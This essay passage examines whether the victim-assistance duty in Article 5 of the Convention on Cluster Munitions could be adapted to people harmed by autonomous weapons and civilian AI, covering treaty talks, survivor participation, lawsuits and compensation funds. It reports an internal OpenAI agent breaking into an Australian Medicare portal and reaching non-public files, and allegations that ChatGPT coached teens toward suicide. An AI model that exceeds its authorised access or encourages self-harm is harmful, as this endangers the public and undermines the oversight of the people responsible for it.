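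The wording of the mandate supports the pessimists. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text overnight. Løvold publishes through Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but his account is detailed. By about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates had removed both by half past three. The resulting mandate has no settled content and does not guarantee a binding instrument.

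There is therefore no draft treaty to which victim assistance could be added, and states that could not agree to mention prohibitions are unlikely to take on duties to survivors. The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war includes an assistance clause, but it has the same "in a position to do so" loophole as the Mine Ban Treaty. The much stronger Article 5 was negotiated outside the CCW, after talks on cluster munitions had stalled there too.

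Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could take the same route. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules. It has also identified a way around the consensus rule within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of members can convene a negotiating conference open to all states by agreeing to a written proposal. Somebody would still have to propose an article on victims, but either route would make that easier.

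### Disabled people and survivors

Survivor participation, the Convention's other precedent, has clearer advocates. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (Díaz Figueroa, Henao Orozco and colleagues, 2023, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*) argues that governments have excluded disabled people, including survivors of conflict, from the autonomous weapons talks. Its four authors include Jesús Martínez, a landmine survivor from El Salvador, and Wanda Muñoz Jaime, a consultant on victim assistance, who both took part in the Oslo Process.

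They found that, as of September 2022, no organisation representing disabled people had taken part in the CCW's meetings on the subject, and found no evidence that governments had consulted such organisations at home. They regard this exclusion as a breach of the right to be consulted under the CRPD.

They also give practical reasons. A targeting system might mistake an assistive device for a weapon, a danger that Gerard Quinn, then the UN's special rapporteur on disability, had raised in 2021. Disabled people also find it harder to get aid during a war and justice after it. In a Handicap International survey the authors cite, three-quarters of disabled respondents said conflict had left them without adequate access to basics such as water, shelter, food or health care.

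The paper uses a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children, to show how little victims of remote warfare can expect. The Pentagon disciplined nobody and said it was considering "condolence payments". The relatives were still waiting when the paper was written. A duty like the one in Article 5 would have entitled them to help without any finding of fault, but from the government of Afghanistan, where they lived, rather than from the United States.

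The paper acknowledges that the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear treaties all had existing victims to consult, whereas autonomous weapons had none. It replies that survivors of other weapons still have relevant experience, and that disabled people have a right to be heard on any subject that affects them. This is a convincing argument for including survivors in the discussions, but a weaker reason to expect them to have influence. The Ban Advocates could describe what cluster munitions had done to them, while survivors of other weapons could not speak about autonomous weapons in the same way. Martínez and Muñoz Jaime recall survivors' contributions as "fundamental" to Article 5, which is a stronger claim than the successive drafts support.

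Díaz Figueroa and colleagues conclude by asking governments to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW that guarantees meaningful human control, and to include the views of disabled people and other marginalised groups. Survivors had a similar role in the Oslo Process, where they pressed for a duty to assist victims, but Díaz Figueroa and colleagues do not ask for an article on victim assistance.

Governments that agreed to survivor participation would still have to pay for people to attend. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity & Inclusion told the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic that a "huge reduction in funding" had limited her organisation's ability to bring survivors to conferences. Stricter visa rules, especially in the United States, have added to the difficulty.

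### Civilian AI

No author appears to have proposed Article 5 as a model for helping people harmed by civilian AI, or the Ban Advocates as a model for involving those people in governing it. A reader would have to draw the analogy by combining Article 36's recommendation, the disability-rights argument and separate calls for remedies.

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues come closest to such a proposal. They cite survivors' part in the cluster munitions treaty as a precedent and criticise governments for leaving disabled people out of national consultations on both AI and autonomous weapons. They argue that including disabled people in training data is not enough, and that disabled people should help decide which uses of a system are acceptable. But they use the precedent to argue for participation, not for medical care, income or other help for people harmed by civilian AI.

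The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations resulting from AI systems. People whom an AI system harms without violating their human rights have no claim to a remedy under this requirement, whereas victim assistance under Article 5 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not depend on a rights violation.

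People harmed by AI also have no recognised role of their own in the main UN forum on the subject, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, with a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The founding resolution opened it to governments and "stakeholders", a broad category that includes academics, civil society and the companies whose products have harmed people. Those harmed could attend with a civil society group, much as survivors came to Dublin with the Cluster Munition Coalition.

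They have had more success with national and state legislators. In September 2025 three parents testified to a US Senate subcommittee about their children's use of chatbots. One was Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son died by suicide after long exchanges with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia also supported a California law on companion chatbots, which the governor signed the following month. The law requires operators to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and it allows people injured by a violation to sue. Like the Ban Advocates, Garcia used personal testimony to support specific legal duties. However, the California law only provides for reparation, so a family that cannot prove a violation gets no help from it.

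## Would the model work for AI harms?

A person harmed by an AI system can complain to the company, take the dispute to an ombudsman or regulator, or sue. In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) find obstacles at every stage of these routes. Many people never learn that an AI system was involved. Pittsburgh, for example, used a predictive policing algorithm for twenty months before a research paper made it public. Others know but cannot get the evidence. Teachers in Houston who risked dismissal over an algorithm's ratings could not check them, because the developer treated the algorithm as a trade secret. They had to sue their schools, and a federal judge ruled that the programme had violated their civil rights.

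Most people harmed by AI end up with no remedy. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the responses to 1,060 AI incidents in a public database. Those responsible made some kind of statement in 51 per cent of cases, but only 15 per cent involved any remedy and 6 per cent mentioned compensation. The database relies mainly on news reports, so it probably misses some private settlements. Pi and Proctor found that people in psychological distress rarely get the kind of support that Article 5 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions requires.

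The European Union has made lawsuits easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which EU governments approved in October 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence, breaks safety rules or sells a product that obviously malfunctions. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not qualify on their own.

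A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue on the basis of fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, where a company had broken a legal duty, could have presumed that the breach caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 for lack of consensus. Even if it had passed, claimants would have needed to win a case before they received anything.

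### A bereaved family

On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and that the company also faces dozens of private suits. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the eight states rely on consumer protection law and allege, among other things, that ChatGPT coached people to commit suicide. The allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

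Suppose a family in Iowa, one of the eight states, loses a sixteen-year-old son to suicide. His parents find months of conversations with a chatbot and believe the chatbot encouraged him. Suppose also that the United States has accepted a duty worded like Article 5 but covering AI.

The son would count as a victim, and so would his parents and sister, because the Convention's definition includes affected families. The definition also requires the weapon to have caused the harm. This is rarely hard to prove with a submunition, since a surgeon can find the fragments. But the company that made the chatbot could argue that suicide has many causes, and the family could spend years disputing that in court. An AI version of Article 5 would need a test that is easier to meet, such as a record of conversations about suicide in the period before the death.

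A government focal point, probably in a health department, would arrange for somebody to assess the family's needs. The mother may have stopped working and the sister may be unable to face school. The government would then owe them psychological support, any medical care they needed, and help to stay in work and education. None of this would require a court ruling or imply that the company had done wrong. Article 5 would not give the family damages, an apology or a safer chatbot, so they might still want to sue.

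Taxpayers would pay for the help, and the developer would owe nothing. The government would also have to consult bereaved parents, people who had survived suicide attempts, and their organisations about its national plan. Article 5 would require officials to seek out parents such as Megan Garcia, who have had to approach legislators themselves.

### Harms that nobody reports

To assist victims under Article 5, a government must be able to find them. This may be harder for AI harms, because neighbours hear a submunition explode, while the only record of an AI harm may be on a company's servers.

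Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister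 says it took 'way too long'*).

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or other personal information, so there may be nobody to assist. If the agent had copied such records, the patients would have gone nearly three months without a warning, and no official could have assessed their needs.

A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only part of this delay. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, so the law would also have to require companies to look for harm. The government lost more time because the email went to a general inbox. A focal point for AI incidents could have prevented that. Disclosure would need to be compulsory too, whereas the Convention only encourages it.

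### Varied harms and uncertain causes

People injured by submunitions tend to need similar things, such as surgery, artificial limbs, counselling and work. AI harms have much less in common. The Dutch government paid €30,000 each to families that an algorithm had wrongly flagged for benefits fraud. A tutoring company's hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. These people mainly needed somebody to reverse the decision and compensate them for the money they had lost, though counselling might help some of them.

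The best reply is to limit the duty to death, physical injury and serious psychological harm, and to give people stronger rights of appeal against wrong decisions. This would make assistance workable but would exclude many people harmed by AI.

Uncertainty about what caused a harm matters much less for assistance than for compensation. A health service can counsel a grieving family without deciding why their son died. Even when somebody has to pay compensation, the law can simplify the question of cause. The US vaccine injury programme lists particular injuries with time limits, and presumes that the vaccine caused any injury that matches the list. A similar list for chatbots would have weaker scientific support, because researchers know far more about reactions to vaccines than about how conversations with a chatbot affect the risk of suicide.

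Autonomous weapons raise a different problem of proof. A survivor of a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person or the drone's software chose the target, so a duty limited to victims of autonomous weapons could exclude people because they lack information that only the attacker has. The model Camins (2023) proposes in *Bridging Fault Lines* would avoid this problem by extending victim assistance to everyone harmed by armed conflict, whatever the weapon and whether or not the attack was lawful. It copies most of the steps listed in Article 5.

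### Companies and taxpayers

Disarmament treaties bind states because states use the weapons, whereas private companies cause many AI harms. A government could still have a duty to help the people harmed, because a state's duty under Article 5 rests on its responsibility for people on its soil, not on having caused the harm. Camins adds that most of the help victims need, such as medical care and education, is already a normal function of the state. Governments also have more power over companies than Laos has over the United States. They can tax, regulate and sue a company, though this is harder when the company is foreign.

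The remaining danger is that the developer avoids paying. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports wide scholarly support for compensating people harmed by AI without proof of fault, but much less for having governments finance it. Vaccines protect the public, whereas companies develop AI largely for profit, so public money could cover their losses while they kept the gains. Developers might also take fewer precautions. Tran makes an exception for risks that the state is closely involved in creating. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposed a state-backed scheme for harms from regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision with temporary exemptions from some rules.

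Camins answers a similar worry about armies by keeping assistance separate from reparation. Her draft preserves every existing claim against a wrongdoer and requires states that fought in a conflict to contribute to the cost of assistance. She concedes that governments might still use assistance as an excuse to avoid reparations. There is some reason to worry, since past users of cluster munitions still owe victims nothing under the Convention. If an AI law left the developer's share to be decided later, lawmakers might never decide it.

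### Fairness to other people in need

A second family in the same Iowa town might also lose a child to suicide, with no chatbot involved. Their grief would be no lighter, and it would be wrong for a public service to counsel one family and turn the other away. Article 5 forbids this kind of preference, and Camins would forbid it too. The solution is to improve bereavement services for everybody.

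Even if everyone gets the same service, a special duty towards AI victims would oblige the government to count them, make a plan, set a budget and find people who had not come forward. It could also bring in new money. Compensation from the industry is easier to reserve for AI victims than public services are, because it pays for harm the industry's products have caused and takes nothing from other people who need those services.

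### Consultation without power

Governments can consult people and then ignore them, and participation under the Convention has been uneven. A law on AI could do better by giving people who have been harmed voting seats on the body that spends the money, paying their expenses, and requiring officials to publish their reasons for rejecting advice.

Those who take part may also speak for only some of the people affected. Bereaved parents have become prominent in the United States, but job applicants rejected by software are unlikely to organise, because they often do not know that software was involved. The Ban Advocates were not representative either, since a charity recruited and trained them, but they could still usefully explain which services were missing because they knew from experience. Dividing money between groups requires broader representation, so the voting seats for those decisions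 should cover several kinds of harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has recommended an AI ombudsman, which would help by hearing from people who belong to no campaign.

### A fund that the industry pays for

A lawsuit can make a developer pay, but only after a long dispute. Article 5 provides help early, at public expense. A compensation fund could provide help early and have AI companies pay for it.

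Compensation schemes in other dangerous industries offer models. Camins points to an international fund for oil pollution. Companies that receive oil pay for the fund, which supplements strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Tran describes the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents, under which victims claim from the reactor's operator without proving fault. The operator's insurance covers at least €700 million, the state where the reactor stands adds at least €500 million, and the treaty's members together add at least €300 million.

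In the Iowa case, the fund could pay for counselling and lost wages as soon as the family produced the record of conversations. It could decide on a larger cash payment later, using a presumption about the cause. The family could still sue, with any damages reduced by what the fund had already paid, and the fund could recover its costs from a developer that lost in court.

Early help would be cheap compared with litigation. If 1,000 families a year each received support worth $20,000, the annual cost would be $20 million. The $942 million that states won from Meta with similar consumer protection claims would cover that for 47 years.

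The hardest question is which companies should pay. A nuclear operator is usually large and easy to identify, but the company responsible for an AI harm may not be. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm may be too small to compensate victims, and Meta's responsibility is legally unsettled. A levy on the largest model developers would raise the money more reliably, but a careless local firm would then pay nothing unless the fund could recover money from it. The levy could also vary with risk, just as *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests lower insurance premiums for AI agents with better safeguards.

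US politicians have already proposed special charges on AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's plan for technology firms to finance a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Such a fund could also cover care for injured people. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill for strict liability, arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a company's laboratory. Strict liability would make a fund easier to finance, because developers would have more reason to insure and the fund could recover its costs without proving negligence. Strict liability alone would still leave the Iowa family waiting for a judgment.

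An international fund would be harder to set up, and Tran doubts that rival powers would agree to one. National funds would do little for people in countries without large AI companies to tax. Those countries would need the kind of outside help that Article 6 of the Convention was meant to provide.

### Which parts would carry over

| Element of the Convention | Fit with AI harms | Reason or change needed |
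|---|---|---|
| Help without a finding of fault | Transfers readily | Fault is often harder to prove for AI |
| Families count as victims | Transfers readily | Relatives may need care and income |
| Focal point, plan and budget | Transfers readily | The focal point should also receive companies' reports |
| Equal treatment of people with the same needs | Transfers readily | General health services can provide most of the care |
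| Proof that the weapon caused the harm | Needs changing | Use need for services and a presumption for cash |
| Government collects data on victims | Needs changing | Companies must look for harm and report it |
| Victim's state pays | Needs changing | Add an industry levy and a right to recover costs |
| Consultation with victims | Needs changing | Add voting seats and cover several kinds of harm |
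| Care and inclusion as the main remedy | Does not fit wrong decisions | People need the decision reversed |
| Past users only encouraged to help | Does not fit | Governments can compel companies |
| Assistance tied to a ban | Does not fit most civilian AI | The products stay on sale |

The absence of a ban may matter most in the long run. If the Convention's members keep their promises, the number of new cluster munition victims should eventually fall. Chatbots will stay on sale, and a company might come to treat payments to a fund as an ordinary business cost. Raising its contributions when its products harm more people would give it a reason to prevent further harm. A treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people would be much closer to the Convention, because it would also deal with a prohibited weapon, physical injuries and governments as the main users. Article 5 could go into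 such a treaty with few changes, provided that survivors did not have to prove that a machine had selected them as targets.
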